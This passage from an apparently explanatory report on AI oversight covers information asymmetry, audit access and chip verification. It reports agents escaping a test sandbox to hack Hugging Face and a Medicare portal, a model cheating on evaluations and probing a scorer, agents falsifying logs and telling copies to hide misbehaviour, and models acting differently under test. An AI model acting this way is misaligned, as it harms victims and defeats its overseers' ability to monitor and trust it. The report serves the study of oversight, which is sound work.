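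But this arrangement fails for a model that threatens people wherever it runs, since Chile could refuse to admit Plover and still be exposed to an attack launched elsewhere. Someone has to be able to stop the developer of such a model in its home country. If that country's government will not do it, only an international body with binding powers could, and that kind of body is the most easily accused of concentrating power.

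### What surveys say about trust

Public opinion gives little support to the companies and only patchy support to governments. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries between January and April 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*, asking how far they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own country to do so, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece.

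That survey did not compare governments with companies, but another Pew survey did, though only in the United States. In August 2024, 59 per cent of 5,410 American adults said they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent said the same of their government's ability to regulate it effectively. Pew published the results in April 2025 in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The two questions were about different tasks, so the three-point gap does not mean that Americans would rather leave the decisions to companies.

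Neither survey included a question about the UN. The European Union's score is the nearest thing to evidence about a regulator above the national level, and it suggests that people can trust one. But the Union has its own laws and courts, which a new UN agency would lack. The 25 countries surveyed also did not include China or Chile.

Pew asked about AI in general, and many respondents were probably thinking of chatbots or faked videos rather than who should approve a frontier model before training. All the answers predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction. Someone who trusts their own government to regulate AI might want it to join an international agency, or might see no need for one.

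## What developers know that overseers do not

Information asymmetry can make it hard to trust even an honest AI company. Economists have long studied it between sellers and buyers, and between drivers and their insurers. They distinguish *hidden information* (what a product or person is like) from *hidden action* (what someone does when the other side cannot watch).

### Hidden information and hidden action

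Zhang (2025, *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*) traces the study of hidden information to the economist George Akerlof, who showed that markets work badly when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Suppose Plover, the invented model from the earlier examples, could guide a novice through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus, and only a filter prevents it. Its developer knows this from its own tests, but the Chilean government sees only a model that refuses to help. The government would see the same refusal from a rival model that lacks the ability, so the rival's developer gets no credit for having the safer product.

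As an example of hidden action, suppose Plover's system card reports six weeks of testing. The testers did spend six weeks on Plover, but after ten days they lost most of their chips to another project and filled the remaining time with a short checklist. Even if every number in the card is correct and Plover is harmless, the company was careless and may be careless again with its next model.

An overseer could discover the virus problem by testing Plover, but the same tests would reveal almost nothing about the lost chips. To learn about those, it would need internal records or an employee willing to talk. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that one party can know more than the other both before the two make an arrangement and after one of them has acted on it. Chile's government knows less than the company when it decides whether to admit Plover, and afterwards it may not know whether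 the company has loosened the filter.

A developer doesn't know everything about its own model. If its tests missed an ability, an overseer who read all of the developer's files would learn only that the tests had found nothing.

### What a developer holds

Outsiders usually lack five things that would help them check a safety claim:

- **Unreleased models.** The most capable model may be one that only the company's staff can use. Outsiders cannot test it and may not know that it exists.
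- **Training records.** These can show which topics the company removed from the training material, and how much text on subjects such as pathogens got past its filters.
- **Failed tests.** A company can publish the results it obtained with safeguards switched on, which make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a way around them. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings.
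- **Internal incidents.** OpenAI told METR about incidents involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.
- **Versions without safeguards.** A version that the company has not trained to refuse shows what a thief or a clever user might eventually get out of the model.

Outsiders sometimes get to see this material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. An outsider with only the system cards would have struggled to reach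 either conclusion.

The companies kept considerable control over what the public learned. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the exercise without the public being told. Four companies stayed, and readers cannot know whether a fifth left after seeing its results. METR also let the companies remove details, and mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

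### How much a favourable report is worth

Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe. A government that knows only this should be 80 per cent confident that any given model is safe. Each developer then reports on its own model. All 80 developers of safe models say "safe", and so do 18 of the 20 developers of unsafe ones. Of these 98 favourable reports, 80 are true, so a favourable report raises the government's confidence from 80 per cent to only about 82. The government has learned little because it would probably have received the same report if the model had been unsafe.

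Now suppose an independent tester examines the models and every safe model passes. If the test catches half of the 20 unsafe models, the other ten pass along with the 80 safe ones, and confidence that a passing model is safe rises to 89 per cent. If the test catches 19 of the 20, only one unsafe model passes, and confidence rises to 99 per cent.

The test matters even more to a suspicious government, which might start out only 50 per cent confident.

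| What the government learns | Confidence if it started at 80% | Confidence if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer says the model is safe | 82% | 53% |
| The model passes a test that catches half of unsafe models | 89% | 67% |
| The model passes a test that catches 95% of unsafe models | 99% | 95% |

The two governments are still 29 percentage points apart after hearing from the developer, but less than four points apart after the better test. Two rival powers that disagree about a company could therefore nearly agree about its model, if they both trusted the test.

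All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example also treats safety as yes or no and assumes that the model tested is the one customers will use. The arithmetic is the same whether the 18 developers lied or honestly missed the danger. A penalty for false statements might make some of the liars tell the truth, but it would not prevent honest mistakes. If the penalty cut the 18 false reports to ten, a favourable report would be as informative as a pass in the weaker test.

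The assumption that safe models never fail is also generous. If the better test wrongly failed eight of the 80 safe models, a pass would still be almost as strong evidence of safety as before. But 27 models would now fail, and an overseer who banned them all would be wrong about three times in ten. The developers of the eight safe models would have good reason to complain.

### When a fine deters

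Fines can deter hidden action if the regulator is likely enough to discover it. Suppose that a company with a turnover of $40 billion could gain $1 billion by skipping tests that the law requires and releasing its model early. The fine is $1.2 billion, or 3 per cent of turnover, the usual maximum for a large developer under the EU's AI Act. If the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the expected fine is $600 million, and the company still gains $400 million on average. The breach stops being profitable only when the chance of detection exceeds about 83 per cent.

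This assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, that the regulator always imposes the full fine on a company it catches, and that the company keeps the $1 billion. It also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and exclusion from the market. If the regulator could also confiscate the gain, a 46 per cent chance of detection would be enough. But a regulator that imposed only half the maximum fine, or $600 million, could not deter the breach even if it caught every offender, because the fine would be less than the $1 billion gain.

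Few regulators could hope to detect five out of six breaches from documents the companies wrote. If the chance of detection were one in five, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, an eighth of the company's turnover, to deter a breach. A government that finds such fines politically impossible would instead have to detect more breaches, which requires better access.

### Three depths of access

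*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. It finds that outside auditors of the leading models could mostly only send the models questions and read their answers.

| What the overseer gets | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Dangerous answers that a tester manages to provoke | Rare failures and hidden triggers |
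| The model's internals ("white-box") | Suppressed abilities, and weaknesses that few people would guess | How the company trained and tested the model |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Shortcuts, earlier test results and the reasons for decisions | Anything that nobody at the company noticed |

A tester who gets Plover to explain how to grow a virus has proved that the danger exists, but 10,000 refusals prove much less, because another wording might still work and nobody can try them all. A developer that knew the questions could also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers learn more from queries if the developer gives them a version without safeguards and lets them read the model's written reasoning.

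*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nonetheless defends queries as the minimum for any audit. Unlike documents, queries provide evidence of how the actual system behaves, and they are less likely to leak the company's secrets.

With access to the internals, a tester can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing which wording might work. The result is often a string of gibberish that no person would think to type. The tester can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. If Plover explains how to grow the virus after a little of this fine-tuning, it probably had most of the knowledge already.

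Examining a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues discuss a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Querying the model can reveal this flattery but cannot rule it out. If a tester could show that the numbers inside the model did not represent the user's politics, the model could not be adapting its answers to them. The methods for reading those numbers are still imperfect, so an overseer could not yet base a licensing decision on them.

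An overseer would have needed documents and interviews with staff to learn that the testers had lost their chips, because neither querying the model nor examining its internals would have revealed it. Documents also help auditors choose better tests, because auditors can then look where the company did not. In the earlier example, where each test catches half of the unsafe models, passing a second test would raise confidence from 89 to 94 per cent if the two tests' misses were independent, but would not raise it if both tests missed the same models.

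*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the time evaluators get with a model as a separate matter. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run the tests it already has, but it can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

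Evaluators can also receive limited information. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That assurance is useful, but it is another self-report from the developer.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Outsiders could leak information to rivals, and an outsider who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word could work out some of its design. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on the premises. They add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival developers regularly try to hire those employees.

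### What access does not cure

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents. METR still could not work out how capable the model was.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with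 a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, or it may have found an easier way. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one scoring rule and covered under the other two. METR judged that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading ones. Although it had tested the model itself, it based this judgment partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

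Part of the difficulty is a shortage of hard tasks, because when a model solves every task in a test, testers learn only the minimum it can do. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Britain's AI Security Institute has the same problem with its cyberattack tests. By May, two models could complete nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its test sets, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

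Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If evaluators see less misbehaviour in the next model, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which by testing the model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

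Nobody knows whether today's tests catch half of unsafe models or 95 per cent, so a government cannot know whether a pass should make it 89 or 99 per cent confident that a model is safe. Researchers could estimate the catch rate for some dangers by secretly planting flaws in models and seeing how often testers find them. This would reveal less about dangers nobody has thought of.

### Staff, money and computing power

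Overseers often cannot afford even the tests they know how to run. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports the institute's finding that models solve more problems when testers let them work for longer. Testers measure this work in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A task that would take a human expert an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that would take a week uses billions. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stops too early may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

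Testing a model on long tasks is expensive. If one attempt at a week-long task uses 2 billion tokens, at $10 per million tokens, it costs $20,000. Ten attempts at each of thirty such tasks would cost $6 million for a single model. The American government's testing body has about $10 million a year for everything it does.

Britain's institute is the best-funded in the world, with about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Developers can reduce the cost of testing by providing free tokens, as they do for METR. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that a separate British project on biological threats will receive up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such gifts allow tests that might not otherwise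 happen, but a company that supplies the tokens can influence how thoroughly an overseer tests its model.

Money does not guarantee access either. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The following month a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements with the developers (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

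The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most governments lack the expertise to evaluate leading models. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, let alone a testing institute.

Borrowed test results would fill only part of the gap. The Panel notes that the means of evaluating AI are concentrated in a few places and languages. A British evaluation of Plover might reveal little about how it answers in Mapudungun, the language of Chile's Mapuche people. An international body could employ one team to test Plover for Chile and a hundred other countries, and could pay for tests in more languages. But it would have to recruit many of the team from the same few hundred specialists that developers, private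 auditors and the British institute want to hire.

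## How far developers' own safety claims have held up

A government that cannot afford to test Plover could check how well the developer's earlier safety claims held up. For each claim, it would want to know who discovered the truth, how long the public waited to learn it, and whether an outsider could have discovered it sooner. The best-documented cases come from 2026, when models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing or training them.

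### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until July 2026, OpenAI believed that its test environment kept its models off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the public had no evidence of this beyond the company's own statements. Agents escaped the environment, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and obtained credentials and some private data.

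The first warning signs came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The managers handling the incident did not know about the message board, so they repaired the service and let the tests resume. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led it to act sooner, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several.

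Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs.

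Hugging Face, the victim, therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI, the company that caused it. But Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack, and the best evidence of the attack's origin was in OpenAI's records. An embedded evaluator reading those records in late May might have raised the alarm. OpenAI's own team had the same opportunity, though, and its warning never reached the people who needed it.

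OpenAI says one of its monitoring systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The system reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests. The claim may be true, but it concerns the system as it stood in late August, when OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like.

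### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study how its agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators also changed the explanation. In July the accepted account, as told by Fortune (2026), was that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. An overseer who believed the first account might have told OpenAI to hide the answers better, which would not have removed the agents' main reason for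 going there.

The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and read material that outsiders normally cannot see, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The warnings in May fell outside the agreed dates. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check it, so their report provides no support for OpenAI's reassuring claim about monitoring.

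OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the visit. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. METR stands by its conclusions but admits, as it did with its Frontier Risk Report, that concern about companies' future cooperation affected some of its wording and redactions.

METR examined roughly 1,300 records of AI agents' activity and found that in more than 7 per cent of them, an agent had falsified part of what the record showed. These attempts were small and easy to spot, but future inspectors may have to check whether the model, as well as the company, has altered a log.

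The UN Scientific Panel, in a brief published two months after OpenAI's admission, blames several layers of protection that failed together, including monitoring and the company's response (Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). Because the Panel had no access of its own, it would probably have missed any important fact that OpenAI left out. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

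### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around a block on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed the breach. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show who knew about it and when (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Length | Who knew |
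|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 September to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and, from the second day, Australian officials |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It had recorded the case by 12 August, and may have known a little earlier. It sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

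The 29 days in the middle are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and the victim did not. During the longest delay, OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach and so could not report it. Australia could have known on the first day if its own systems had detected the intrusion, and its investigation is examining why they didn't (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

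OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and nothing published so far contradicts it. The government's first account has held up less well. Ministers said the agent's dealings with three other official websites appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), but the tabled documents indicate that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A government that depends on a company for the facts can unintentionally pass on an overly reassuring account.

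Disclosure has since become faster. When another OpenAI agent hacked a system in New South Wales in the autumn, the company told the state government within 48 hours, compared with 83 days in the Medicare case. Kwon credited real-time monitoring. The victim could respond while the evidence was fresh, although the monitoring didn't prevent the hack. More old cases may emerge, because OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

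### Intrusions at other developers

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest test took place in April. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed unauthorised intrusions during testing.

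Anthropic deserves credit for its disclosures, but for up to about three months the public could not know that the company's test arrangements had failed. OpenAI's admission may have prompted its rivals to search their own records. If so, that admission did more than any outside check to reveal problems at other companies.

METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies. METR now wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder). According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. An international body that received reports from both victims and developers could match them. In July, such a body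 might have linked Hugging Face's report of an attack to OpenAI's unexplained internet activity, if OpenAI had reported the activity when its staff first saw it.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A company can make a promise sincerely and later abandon it. In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

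Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if the others carried on, because the least careful would then set the pace. It has a point, and two rival governments face the same difficulty. The new version also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage.

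Anthropic made the change openly, but a government that had relied on the pledge could neither object in advance nor hold the company to it. OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies make their precautions depend on what competitors do, one careless developer can lead the rest to relax theirs.

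### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it had essentially reached the top score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and humans can solve all of them. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with one *harness* and 62.7 per cent with another.

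A harness is the software that presents a task to a model and manages what the model can remember. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The lower score came from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and which ARC Prize considers the fair basis for comparison. OpenAI's claim is accurate for its own set-up, and customers who use that set-up may get better performance, but someone comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the lower figure.

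The public got the correction without delay because an outside organisation owned the test and had access to the model. Few safety claims get such a check. A developer advertising Astra's puzzle-solving has good reason to use the best harness, but one reporting how well a model plans a cyberattack has reason to use a poor one, since a low score makes the model look safer. If the choice of harness can change a score by 37 points, an overseer should specify the harness or ask for the highest score anyone has achieved.

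### When companies held back

Some of the evidence favours the developers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The company says this work came at significant cost and delayed its research. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, although only six months earlier it had withdrawn its general pledge to pause.

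In September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This decision suggests that OpenAI does not always put sales first.

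Outsiders can confirm some of these decisions more easily than others. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but a company that shelves a model may still use it internally. A pause in training is harder to confirm because it happens inside data centres, where a company could stop the runs it has named and continue others.

Outside tests have also supported some of the companies' unfavourable statements about their own models. OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK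 government tests*, 2026). The result is consistent with OpenAI's warning that Astra was more dangerous than its predecessor, though it doesn't prove that the company set its threshold in the right place.

### What the scorecards measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares developers more systematically, scoring them on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

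Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights from theft. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score badly, so the lower figure may partly reflect secrecy.

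OpenAI scored highest in that study, at 83 per cent, about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers were not trying to predict such an event, and they could not have learned from public documents that OpenAI would leave its monitoring off during a dangerous test. A high score is evidence that a company publishes what it promised to publish. Chile's government could use it to decide which companies' documents to read first, but could not rely on it to decide which models to trust.

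### How much a company's own record can prove

Most of what is known about these cases came from the developers. The UN Panel also relies on developers' evidence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask the Panel to explain how it corrects for this reliance.

A company's admissions are generally more believable than its reassurances, because it has little to gain from inventing a failure. OpenAI's statement that it missed warnings in May is strong evidence that it did. Its statement that better monitoring would have caught the attack is weaker evidence, because it helps restore confidence and the outside investigators did not test it. Warnings that a model is dangerously capable are more believable than reassurances but less believable than admissions, since they can also advertise the model.

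Later corrections are not necessarily a bad sign. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a dated correction preserves the record of what a company knew at the time, whereas a silent change would hide it. OpenAI added dated updates to its first account of the incident as the investigation went on.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its safety. Suppose one developer's models break into other systems 20 times in a year, and the company searches its logs carefully and reports 10 cases. A second developer's models do so 40 times, but that company barely checks its logs and reports 2. Judged by the published figures, the second company seems five times safer, although its models caused twice as many break-ins. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no intrusions like OpenAI's.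 That is better evidence than silence from a company that has not searched, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the search.

Governments could make the problem worse by penalising every reported incident, since companies would then have less reason to look for them. Requiring companies to search for incidents and report them, with the heaviest penalties for concealment, would create a better incentive. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

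The known cases show that developers do not always understand and control what their models are doing, and that they do not hide everything. These cases can't be used to estimate how many safety claims are false, because nobody has checked a random sample, and the cases that became public are the ones that a company or a victim happened to find.

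## Which safety claims can be verified across borders

An international body could check developers' claims systematically instead of waiting for incidents, but some claims are far easier to check than others. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre with little more than the host state's permission. Even with full access, though, they could not prove that a model will never act against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

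Safety claims are also harder to check across a border than at home. A national regulator that doubts a developer can usually still rely on the company that made the chips or the one that runs the data centre. But if China suspects that the US government is helping an American developer to cheat, it has to consider that all these companies may be lying together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, an American research organisation, addresses this case. It covers only AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A few hundred agents attacking a company, as at Hugging Face, would probably use too few chips for such a verification scheme to detect.

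### What each kind of claim requires

| Safety claim | Evidence needed | Who must grant access | Does the method exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used less than a set amount of computing power | A count of chips and records of what they did | Data-centre operator and host state | Counting chips, yes; checking what they did, only in part |
| The developer ran the declared test on the declared model | The model, the test and a computer that both sides trust | Developer and host state | Early trials, not yet secure against a hostile government |
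| Safeguards are in place | The complete system that customers use, and samples of later use | Developer and whoever runs the model | For a single check, yes; for every copy all the time, no |
| The developer followed its safety case | Test results, internal records and staff | Developer and host state | In part, through audits and interviews |
| The model will stay under human control | A reliable way to predict its behaviour in new situations | Access alone would not be enough | No |

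All of these claims except the last, which is a forecast about human control, are about events or arrangements that leave traces, such as a power bill, a log file or an employee's memory.

A developer can cheat by lying about the work it declares, by using declared chips for secret work, or by using chips that nobody knows about. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false record nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, a government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre, and the checks on records would make no difference.

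### Counting chips

The simplest scheme combines a chip registry with the visits and cameras proposed for an international agency. Owners would also have to report every sale or move, and inspectors would monitor the exits and check that discarded chips had been destroyed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras would partly fill the gaps between visits.

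New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Millions of chips have already been sold without this tracking, and finding them depends on owners' honesty, sales records and intelligence work.

Chips could eventually report their own location by answering signals from several servers around the world. The delay in each answer would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. This would spare governments many visits. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and a government that extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two years to develop.

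### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a secret data centre would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They measure size in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to a hotel's or hospital's, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

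Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit of about 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government put its chips underground or inside a factory, outsiders could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

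Sales records can also help trace AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. These probably have many owners, but a government that had quietly collected a tenth of them would have enough for a very large training run.

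If the registry captured every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement. A hidden stock would also become outdated, because it would receive no new chips. Whether it became harmless would depend on how quickly developers learned to do more with old chips.

### Checking what the chips did

A count of chips doesn't show whether the operator is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore need the operator's usage records and a way to check whether those records are true.

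Power meters help only a little, because a chip's power use doesn't translate neatly into a number of operations. Depending on the task and the software, a chip may do from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the calculations it could do in theory. Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip may be busy with an undeclared job, but the auditor learns nothing about the job.

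To check a record in detail, inspectors could repeat part of the work. Suppose a company declares that its chips spent March training a medical model. The check would work like this:

1. During training, the company saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used between them.
2. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each snapshot. This is a short code computed from the file, and it reveals any later change.
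3. The inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
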